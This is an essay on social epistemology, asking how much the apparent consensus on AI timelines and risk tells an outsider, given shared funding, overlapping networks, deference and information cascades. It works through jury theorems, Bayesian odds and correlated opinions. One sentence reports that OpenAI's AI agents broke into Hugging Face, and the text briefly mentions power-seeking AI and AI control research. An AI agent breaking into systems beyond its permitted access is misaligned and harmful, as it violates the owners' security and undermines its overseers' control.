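# Deference, concentrated funding and shared networks as sources of apparent consensus in AI strategy

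## The agreement in question and the organisations behind it

AI strategy is the study of how advanced AI is likely to develop, what risks it brings and which actions would help. It is distinct from building AI systems and from making a particular system do what its makers intend. Many people who work on AI strategy agree that AI that transforms the world may arrive soon, that the change may be fast, and that it could be catastrophic.

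Agreement of this kind usually counts in a claim's favour. If many informed people have studied a question and reached the same answer, an outsider has some reason to accept it without repeating their work. But many of these people have also taken money from one funder, know one another, have moved between the same organisations and learned the subject from the same few thinkers. Some may hold the common view through deference, which means adopting or moving towards a view because someone else holds it rather than because one has assessed the reasons for it. How much evidence does their agreement provide?

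### The organisations

The funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The grantmaker became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name*. It now advises other donors too, though Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) still lists Good Ventures as the largest.

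When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Funders tend to judge their own records favourably, but if the claim is even roughly right, one organisation's staff had a large say in which early projects got going.

Many early AI strategy workers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. EA's members are fairly similar to one another. In a 2024 survey, their average age was 32, and about 69% were men, 75% were white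 and 70% leaned left. Coefficient Giving funds both AI research and some of the movement's community work.

The rationalist community overlaps with EA but grew up separately around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for writing about how to reason well. Its members were arguing about the dangers of superhuman AI years before most academics or companies took an interest.

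The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who fear advanced AI have joined them. Nolan and Forlini report that EA adherents have gravitated to all three, often to work on safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021.

Think tanks and research nonprofits work alongside the labs. Forethought studies how the world should prepare for transformative AI. METR measures how long a software task an AI model can complete. Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy. These organisations have close ties to both the funder and the companies. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it is funded by a Coefficient Giving grant, as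 Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

Governments set up their own organisations later. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test leading models for dangerous abilities. They are public bodies, but they recruit from the same pool as the AI companies. Coefficient Giving says that graduates of MATS, a training programme it first funded in 2019, make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

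### Four claims

An early summary from inside Open Philanthropy, the funder, conveniently lists what these people agree on: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined the organisation full-time in 2019 to work on its "Worldview Investigations" team, which examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) recalls the phrase as a summary of the hypotheses under investigation.

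- **Soon** concerns timelines: forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating most work or AI research.
- **Fast** concerns takeoff: the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and above all its speed.
- **Big** concerns the size of the change, and in particular whether AI could make the economy grow explosively.
- **Bad** concerns catastrophe: AI systems that seek power against human wishes, or small groups of people who use AI to seize it.

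The four claims are logically separate. Someone could expect AI to transform the economy within ten years without seeing any special danger in it, or expect a catastrophe a century from now. Together, the claims make a case for urgency, because a large danger that is close and develops quickly leaves little time to learn from mistakes.

They were also hypotheses, at least officially. Carlsmith says the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the reasoning even if they did not trust its staff, and then either be persuaded or point out the error. The team and its colleagues published reports under every heading. The reports had few authors, and the researcher Tom Davidson appears under all four headings on Carlsmith's list.

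The best recent evidence that people hold such views is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* from February 2026. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) The survey polled 59 attendees of a Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

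The survey shows substantial agreement on *soon* and on a version of *bad*. The definition of AGI includes much of *big*. The survey had no question about *fast*, so it cannot show how widely the respondents share that view.

It also doesn't show that AI researchers in general agree. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* compared its results with those of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In the larger survey, the middle half of median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ and the larger survey is more than two years older, which is a long time in this field. But a spread of five years among the safety leaders and more than seventy-five among the researchers suggests that the close agreement is specific to one community.

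### What they dispute

Members of this community disagree with one another in public and at great length, though they can easily seem to think alike.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. Some of the spread comes from differences in how respondents used terms. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Even so, a person at 5% and a person at 95% expect different futures, though they agree that the risk is large enough to work on.

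The range of views is even wider outside the summit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing factions in a debate that many people see as having two sides.

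The sharpest dispute of late 2026 was over whether AI companies should stop. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, started it with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. Plan C applies if there is no such pause. Under it, the companies that care most about safety stay ahead of the rest, then spend their lead on safety research before releasing a superintelligence at the last possible moment. Alexander would much prefer Plan A, but he objects to "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies must halt and their employees must quit whatever their rivals do.

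The replies came quickly:

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.
- Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a conditional version. One company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows.
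- Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as an openly nationalist race. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, made the point while counting Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens, so admiration does not always bring deference.
- Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complained that her colleagues worry far too much about over-regulation when the stakes of under-regulation are so much greater.

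Company leaders are divided too. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured some coordinated slowdown, while other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

A related dispute is whether to work at these companies at all. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic while holding that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He openly discusses the objections to joining: Anthropic may speed up the race; it may already employ too much of the safety community's talent, which invites groupthink; staff may speak less freely; and salary and shares may bias their judgement. He replies that labs can do things outsiders cannot, such as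 safety research on the most advanced models, and he thinks that on balance the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Others see no hope in this approach. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reproduces a post by the physicist Max Tegmark, who says the community has split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". The person who reposted it thinks most of EA is in that camp, and for that reason no longer identifies with the movement.

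These disagreements about what to do are real, and they count against any simple account in which a funder tells people what to think. They are weaker evidence that people reached the four claims independently, because much of the debate starts from *soon* and *bad*. Alexander and Mowshowitz, for example, can argue about whether to quit a lab only because both already believe the lab might build something lethal.

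Opinion on strategy can also shift across the whole community at once. According to Alexander, the conventional wisdom until about 2023 was that a global pause had little chance, but ChatGPT then drew the public's attention to AI and the community put more effort into seeking a pause. That looks like a sensible response to events, but Alexander adds that newer members don't know anyone ever took Plan C seriously, while older ones act as if everybody knows it has been debunked. If he is right, some people have adopted the current view without learning the reasons for it.

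### The sceptical argument

By autumn 2026, critics were using the suspicion that this network manufactures its own consensus to attack it politically. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had used a web of philanthropies, nonprofits and political committees to drum up support for a government-mandated slowdown. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

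Wang and Williams make an odd pair. One thinks the network exists to slow AI down, and the other thinks it is too compromised to do so. Perhaps different parts of the network pull in different directions. In any case, showing that people have connections does not show that what they believe is false, or even that the connections are why they believe it. The worry needs a more careful statement:

1. Many informed people agree on a claim about advanced AI.
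2. Shared funding, shared contacts and deference largely explain their agreement.
3. Those causes would have produced the agreement whether or not the claim was true.
4. So the agreement adds little evidence for the claim.

The conclusion does not imply that the claim is false or that anyone is dishonest. Even if every believer in short timelines had copied the belief from one person, that person might still be right and might have excellent arguments. A sceptic who accepts the conclusion therefore has to examine the arguments rather than count the believers.

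The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, and each needs its own support. Premise 2 is a causal claim, and establishing it would require knowing how concentrated the money is, how closely people are connected, and how much they defer. The direction of causation is also easy to get wrong. If a funder looks for people who already worry about AI and gives them grants, funding and belief will be correlated even though the grants changed nobody's mind.

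Premise 3 concerns what would have happened had the claim been false, and it does not follow from premise 2. A foundation might pay fifty people to study a question carefully, and all fifty might reach the same answer. Shared funding would explain their agreement in one sense, because none of them would have studied the question without the money. But their agreement would still be good evidence if their study would have led them to a different answer had the facts been different.

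The summit poll is a small case in which premise 3 looks strong. In the discussion under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their fit with a cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited cluster represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That may well be so, but it doesn't address the objection about who was invited. People who think AI poses little danger seldom attend a summit on existential security, so the attendees' average estimate would be high even if the true risk were low.

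One guest list may not represent a whole field, and there is evidence on the other side. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought. In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, he wrote that capability measurements had kept rising when he half expected them to level off, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. Years of working with colleagues who held these views had not fully persuaded him, and the measurements were a large part of why he changed his mind. He would presumably have stayed sceptical if AI progress had stalled.

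Berger is one man describing his own change of mind, and the letter notes that extrapolating from recent gains is how bubbles form. His case also bears mainly on *soon*, where forecasts can be checked against new data every few months. Nobody can check a 25% chance of catastrophe before 2100 against this year's results, so a mistaken consensus on *bad* could last much longer before being corrected. Premise 3 might therefore hold for one of the four claims and fail for another.

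## When agreement is evidence

People find agreement most convincing when many others seem to have reached the same answer independently. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

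A majority's accuracy rises quickly as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. The members behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over many tosses, the share of heads settles near 70%, safely above half. The theorem also implies that if each member is right only 40% of the time, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

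Real groups seldom meet the independence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. Jurors who heard the same convincing liar will tend to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

If we take as given exactly what the jurors heard, their votes are independent again, because one juror's vote gives us no further information about another's. But the theorem still doesn't apply, because it also assumes that jurors are competent, and in the cases with a convincing liar each juror is probably wrong. Dietrich (2008) argues that this problem is general, and that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises at once.

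Suppose the members of a large group share evidence that points the right way in 80% of cases, and each member then judges correctly five times in six. In the other 20% the evidence misleads, and each judges correctly only one time in six. Each member is right 70% of the time overall. A huge group will be right in only 80% of cases, because its majority follows the shared evidence. Adding another thousand members would not improve the group's accuracy, though a new source of evidence might.

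### Five judges

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right before anyone votes. An outsider who already knows that people agree needs Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability of 50% is 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

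A judge who is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, endorses a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3. Her endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If five such judges reach their views independently and all endorse the claim, they multiply the odds by 2.33⁵, or about 69. If four of them copied the fifth, the five endorsements reflect only one judgement and multiply the odds by just 2.33.

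| How the five came to agree | Odds multiplied by | A 50% claim becomes | A 10% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judged independently | 69 | 98.6% | 88% |
| Four copied the fifth half the time | 6.8 | 87% | 43% |
| Four always copied the fifth | 2.33 | 70% | 21% |

The middle row describes four people who each copy the fifth judge on half of all questions and think for themselves on the rest. The outsider cannot tell which they did this time. Once the fifth judge has endorsed the claim, each of the four will endorse it with probability 0.85 if it is true and 0.65 if it is false. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.31, but the four together still raise those odds considerably.

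*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) defines two people as independent about a claim if, whether we suppose the claim is true or false, learning what one person believes should not change the chance that the other believes it. Independent people can still agree very often. Two people who are each right five times in six must reach the same answer at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Widespread agreement in a field is therefore not enough to show that people copied one another.

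### Counting correlated opinions

Between complete independence and complete copying, it helps to have a single number. The effective number of opinions is the number of fully independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. If n people's errors all have the same correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) with one another, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging. When people estimate a quantity independently, the variance of their average error, or how widely it scatters, is inversely proportional to their number. When their errors are correlated, the variance shrinks more slowly as the group grows, and the formula gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise. That number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1.

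For 20 people with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 20/2.9, or about 6.9. With ρ = 0.5 it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.5 that ceiling is two, so a million people count as just under two independent ones, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few. At 0.1 the ceiling is ten, so even a mild correlation matters a great deal in a large field.

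These figures rest on strong assumptions. The formula treats opinions as numerical estimates, weights them equally, and assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of estimates has the same correlation. Few communities meet these conditions. Even the four half-copiers break the assumption of equal correlation, since each one's estimate is more closely correlated with the fifth judge's than with another copier's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some patterns of dependence cannot be described in terms of pairs at all. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If everyone overestimates by ten years, the average will also be ten years too high.

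The correlation, ρ, is between people's errors rather than their opinions, so measuring it directly requires questions with known answers. For a question that nobody can yet settle, ρ is a guess, and the formula is more useful for showing how much the result depends on that guess than for producing a reliable figure.

A shared opinion can be good even when the effective number is low. If the five judges form their own views, meet, and adopt the majority's view, they become unanimous and their errors become perfectly correlated, so they count as one opinion. But that opinion is right 84% of the time, while a lone judge is right 70% of the time. Good discussion makes people both more alike and better informed. In this case, an outsider who hears all five agree should count them as one opinion, but give it more weight than any single judge's opinion deserved before the meeting.

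### Shared evidence, shared method, shared authority

Three arrangements can all make people's errors go together, and they limit the value of agreement in different ways.

With shared evidence, people look at the same data and draw their own conclusions. For example, two astronomers using one telescope may both see a moon that isn't there if the lens has a flaw. But either might also misread a good image, and the other can catch that mistake. Suppose the telescope is as trustworthy as the shared evidence in the earlier example, and the probability that the moon exists starts at 50%. One astronomer's report of a moon raises it to 70%, and a second matching report raises it to about 78%. If the second astronomer had used a separate telescope of the same quality, it would have reached 84%. A second report from the same telescope therefore adds some evidence, but no number of reports from that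 telescope can raise the probability above 80%.

People who share a method may be bound to err in the same way, even if they have no contact and look at different data. Barnett imagines people who tell the sex of a chicken by a simple rule. One woman, Dawn, looks at how the chicken moves its head, and millions of others look at how it struts. Both rules are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an onlooker should consider either sex equally likely. Even if the millions discovered their rule separately and never met, anyone who knew that they all used it could predict all their answers from one person's.

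This case is deliberately unrealistic, because people do misapply methods, and a second user then provides a check on the first, as with the telescope. But it shows that researchers' conclusions can depend on the same thing even if the researchers have no contact. For example, researchers on different continents may all extend the same trend line, and a map of their friendships would not show that shared dependence.

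With shared authority, people take the conclusion itself from someone else. They may never see the evidence or know the method, so they cannot catch an error in either. This is the purest form of dependence, but other cases are easily mistaken for it. A student who hears a proof from a teacher, checks it and agrees did get the belief from the teacher, but the agreement is still evidence because the student could have objected. Suppose the teacher is right five times in six, and the student would notice half of all mistakes and never reject a sound proof. The student's agreement then raises the chance that the proof is right from 83% to about 91%. If the student goes through every line but has never rejected a teacher's proof, sound or not, the checking adds nothing.

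Someone who weighs authorities carefully can be the most accurate member of a community and still add nothing to the evidence for what it believes. Barnett describes a person who asks three reliable friends, each working alone, and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, this person is right about 93% of the time, which makes them the best single source among the four. But anyone who has already heard from the three friends learns nothing more from the fourth opinion.

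### Does a follower add anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person whose belief depends entirely on someone else's can ever add to the evidence for it. Barnett quotes Adam Elga, who thought it "completely uncontroversial" that an extra opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted. But David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have rejected ideas of this kind.

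The standard argument comes from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, whether it is true or false. Once the guru has endorsed a claim, each follower's agreement therefore multiplies the Bayesian odds that the claim is true by exactly one, leaving them unchanged.

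Someone who adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, or 40%, also adds no evidence if they are as likely to adopt the guru's false opinions as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. The second believer may reach the claim independently, such as through another experiment. Or they may listen to the first one's reasons, check for problems the first never considered, and find that the reasons hold up. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

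David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explains the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Suppose sensible people who know a forecaster's record all believe a forecast because that forecaster made it. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who can predict it. A newcomer who learns that they trust the forecaster therefore has a reason to do so too.

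Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that whether a follower's agreement adds support depends on how the follower relies on the source. According to Alves and Posselt, Lackey calls dependence "autonomous" if the follower assesses the source's reliability, stays alert to reasons for doubt and compares the claim with what he or she already knows. They illustrate this with three food analysts. Two have tested a pizza for gluten and disagree. The third did not see the test, but hears both out and sides with the colleague she knows and trusts. Lackey holds that her opinion adds support even though it depends completely on the colleague's. Someone who repeats a claim without this scrutiny does not add support, but Lackey says that person isn't thinking rationally and so hardly counts as an expert. On this view, the example of the guru's followers is little help in deciding how to treat a community of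 competent people.

Barnett's answer to Lackey seems right. The chicken-sexers are all rational and equally competent, yet millions of them still count as one, so irrationality cannot be the whole explanation. How much agreement counts as evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. We learn something from the third analyst's agreement only if we didn't already know that she trusts her colleague, because what we learn is that she does. Barnett gives the example of a student who judges a classmate reliable and plans to copy the classmate's answers, but falls ill and misses the exam. The student's good opinion of the classmate is worth just as much as if the student had copied.

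Coady and Lackey are therefore right that followers can supply evidence, but it is evidence about the person they follow, which limits how much it can support that person's claims. Suppose an outsider thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be guessing. If the forecaster endorses a claim that the outsider considered 50% likely, the outsider should now consider it 70% likely. Followers who have studied the forecaster's record could raise that figure towards 90%, but even ten thousand of them could not raise it further, because a forecaster known to be that accurate is still wrong one time in ten.

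They must also have studied the record separately. If they all trust the forecaster because of the same reputation, their endorsements are not independent. An information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those who chose before them, can produce a large following with very little scrutiny.

### When knowledge explains a consensus

Probabilities of this sort are hard to obtain when the question is whether to trust a whole field. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller (2013) considers an outsider who has no separate way to check a claim. Miller argues that the outsider may attribute experts' agreement to shared knowledge only when that is the best explanation, better than luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front.

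Experts sometimes present a united front despite disagreeing. Miller cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. They would probably have issued a joint statement whatever the truth about safe doses.

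Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- **Shared standards.** The experts must use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they really agree about one thing. Miller's counterexample is the consensus document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, which different parties could sign because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to interpretation.
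- **Varied evidence.** Several lines of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Methods that rest on different assumptions are unlikely to fail in the same way.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree must differ in background, interests and financial ties.

The need for shared standards is in tension with the ideal of independent minds, and Miller objects to Goldman that causal independence is the wrong thing to ask for. People who reason in complete isolation may arrive at the same wording for incompatible reasons, while a large group that divides up the work and criticises the results can know more than any member could alone. Separate people are valuable because they are likely to bring different evidence and assumptions, so it is better to ask about those directly.

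Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that varied evidence is not enough to show that a consensus rests on knowledge. In it, scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies share no visible flaw. It then emerges that tobacco companies supported every study, directly or indirectly. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge no longer seems the best explanation of the agreement. Outsiders see only the evidence that somebody chose to produce, and here one interest may have shaped all of it.

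The example is extreme because tobacco companies stand to make money from a particular answer. A philanthropic funder may have no such stake, but any single influence that determines which studies happen can still make several lines of evidence less independent than they look.

Even a consensus among people with different interests can be wrong. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to make the case. Miller finds several separate causes of the mistaken consensus. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology made the stomach seem too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory on which a single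 course of antibiotics could replace years of antacids. These pressures happened to favor the same conclusion without anyone having to coordinate them.

Miller's conditions are matters of degree. This makes them realistic, since no community is diverse in every respect, but it leaves an outsider to judge which similarities are likely to matter. Miller replies that a broad mix helps even with influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a drug trial balances patients' unknown traits. But random assignment has a mathematical guarantee, and people do not choose their profession at random, so some lack of diversity is almost inevitable in a new field that starts from a worry.

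### Earned agreement

In both the Bayesian approach and Miller's, agreement is earned if people agree because they encountered good evidence and probably would not have agreed had the claim been false.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. Researchers might run sound experiments and believe the results, but work for an employer who would have pressed them into the same conclusion whatever they found. They would have good evidence, but their agreement would be worth little to an outsider, who would have heard the same conclusion either way. If a consensus would form 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, its existence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine, but if it would form 90% of the time in both cases, the odds don't change.

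Agreement among researchers can be evidence for their conclusion even when they share a funder or an office. It may not be evidence if they all used the same faulty method, even if they have never met.

The obvious objection is that we cannot observe whether the experts would still agree if the claim were false. A doctor who says that a drug cured a patient also relies on what would have happened otherwise. But doctors can compare thousands of treated and untreated patients, and there is rarely a control group for a scientific community.

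Inference to the best explanation partly solves this problem. Miller compares it to hearing squeaks in the kitchen, finding chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard, and concluding that there is a mouse, without seeing the mouse or a mouse-free version of the kitchen. An outsider can likewise look for signs of pressure, copying or a common bias, and trust a consensus more if these explain it poorly. Miller grants that the inference is fallible. It also depends on which rival explanations people consider, and a believer and a sceptic may rank those explanations differently for the same reasons they already disagreed.

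For claims about the distant future, it is unclear what "had the claim been false" should mean. Even if a catastrophe that experts fear for 2090 is not going to happen, today's evidence might look exactly as it does, and careful people would agree for the same reasons. It would be unfair to call their agreement unearned. A better question for such claims is whether they would have agreed had today's evidence been weaker. That question is also counterfactual, but records of their past beliefs can sometimes help answer it, because the same people have often faced weaker evidence, either on other questions or on the same question in earlier years.

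## Deferring to others' judgement

People who work on AI strategy often distinguish two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe based only on their own assessment of the arguments. An all-things-considered belief is what they believe after also giving weight to other people's views. For example, a programmer might conclude from the arguments she has read that AI will automate most work by 2050 (her independent impression), notice that the forecasters she most respects expect it by 2035, and settle on 2040 (her all-things-considered belief).

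In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), Sam Clarke explains that people can and should use other people's arguments when forming an independent impression, so long as they find those arguments convincing. The impression stops being independent only when they rely on the person making the argument instead of the reasons given.

People can easily defer without noticing. One commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that when somebody says AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason, listeners may think they are responding to the reason when they are trusting the speaker. They may also never hear the counterarguments. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) lists some warning signs: a claim seems like something everyone knows, or the person who believes it can't recall the evidence or say what would change their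 mind.

If the programmer has chosen her forecasters well, she should plan her career around 2040. But a stranger collecting opinions would learn more from hearing 2050, because 2040 partly reflects what the forecasters have already said.

### Counting one opinion twice

*In defence of epistemic modesty*, by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis (2017), gives an example of how this repetition can distort a group's opinion. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges, but Adam thinks a tree is 80% likely to be an oak and Beatrice thinks 40%. Beatrice averages her figure with Adam's and announces 60%, while Adam sticks to 80%. Charlie privately thinks 40%, averages that with the two figures he has heard, and also announces 60%. If he had known Beatrice's original figure, he would have averaged 80, 40 and 40 and reached 53%. Beatrice's 60% was already half based on Adam's view, so Adam's view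 got half the weight in Charlie's average instead of a third.

The distortion gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more people arrive, each privately 40% confident that the tree is an oak, and follow Charlie's procedure. They will all announce 60%. A visitor would hear all ten people say that the tree is probably an oak, even though nine of them thought it probably wasn't when they looked at it, and the average of the ten independent impressions is 44%.

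Lewis recommends that people state both figures and label them. He thinks the independent impression is usually more helpful to publish, because others can safely combine it with their own. Some AI forecasters try to do this. A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *broad timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and explains that the stated probabilities lean towards the commenter's own view "to avoid deference cascades". The commenter also admits that the two kinds of belief are hard to separate, because even that view developed through conversations with many people.

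### Information cascades

Charlie made a mistake by treating Beatrice's blended figure as her own. But a crowd can be wrong even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own information. Economists published two models of this process in 1992.

Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. What everyone knows slightly favours A. Each diner also has a private tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. Suppose the one diner with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner infers that tip, which cancels her own, so she relies on what everyone knows and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 end up in A, although their tips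 taken together strongly favoured B.

The other model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which in this example is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

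1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can infer the first person's signal. If their own signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two people chose alike, the third copies them whatever their own signal. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh, as though nobody had gone before.

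If the first two people adopted the behaviour, the third is right to copy them even with a signal against it. The first person's choice multiplies the odds that the behaviour is good by 2.33. The second person may have just tossed a coin, so their choice multiplies the odds by only 1.31. Together, the two choices multiply the odds by about 3.05. The third person's own signal divides this by 2.33, which leaves a 57% chance that adopting is the right choice. But the third person would have adopted with either signal, so the fourth person and everyone after them learn nothing from that choice and face the same evidence as the third.

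The chance of a wrong cascade follows from what the first two people can do:

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + half of 0.3) | 59.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 0.7 × half of 0.3, plus 0.3 × half of 0.7 | 21% |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + half of 0.7) | 19.5% |

When the first two people split, the next two face the same probabilities, and so on until some pair agrees. The queue therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the queue. If 25 people voted on their private signals, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time.

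A cascade also starts quickly, with only about a 1 in 2,400 chance that none has begun after ten people. An outsider who sees a thousand people agree should multiply the odds that they are right by 3.05, hardly more than the 2.33 justified by one person's choice.

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a world in which people can see one another's signals as well as their choices. People behave the same way in both worlds until the point where a cascade would begin. After that, visible contrary signals keep accumulating, and a long enough run of them changes people's behaviour. Publishing independent impressions has the same benefit.

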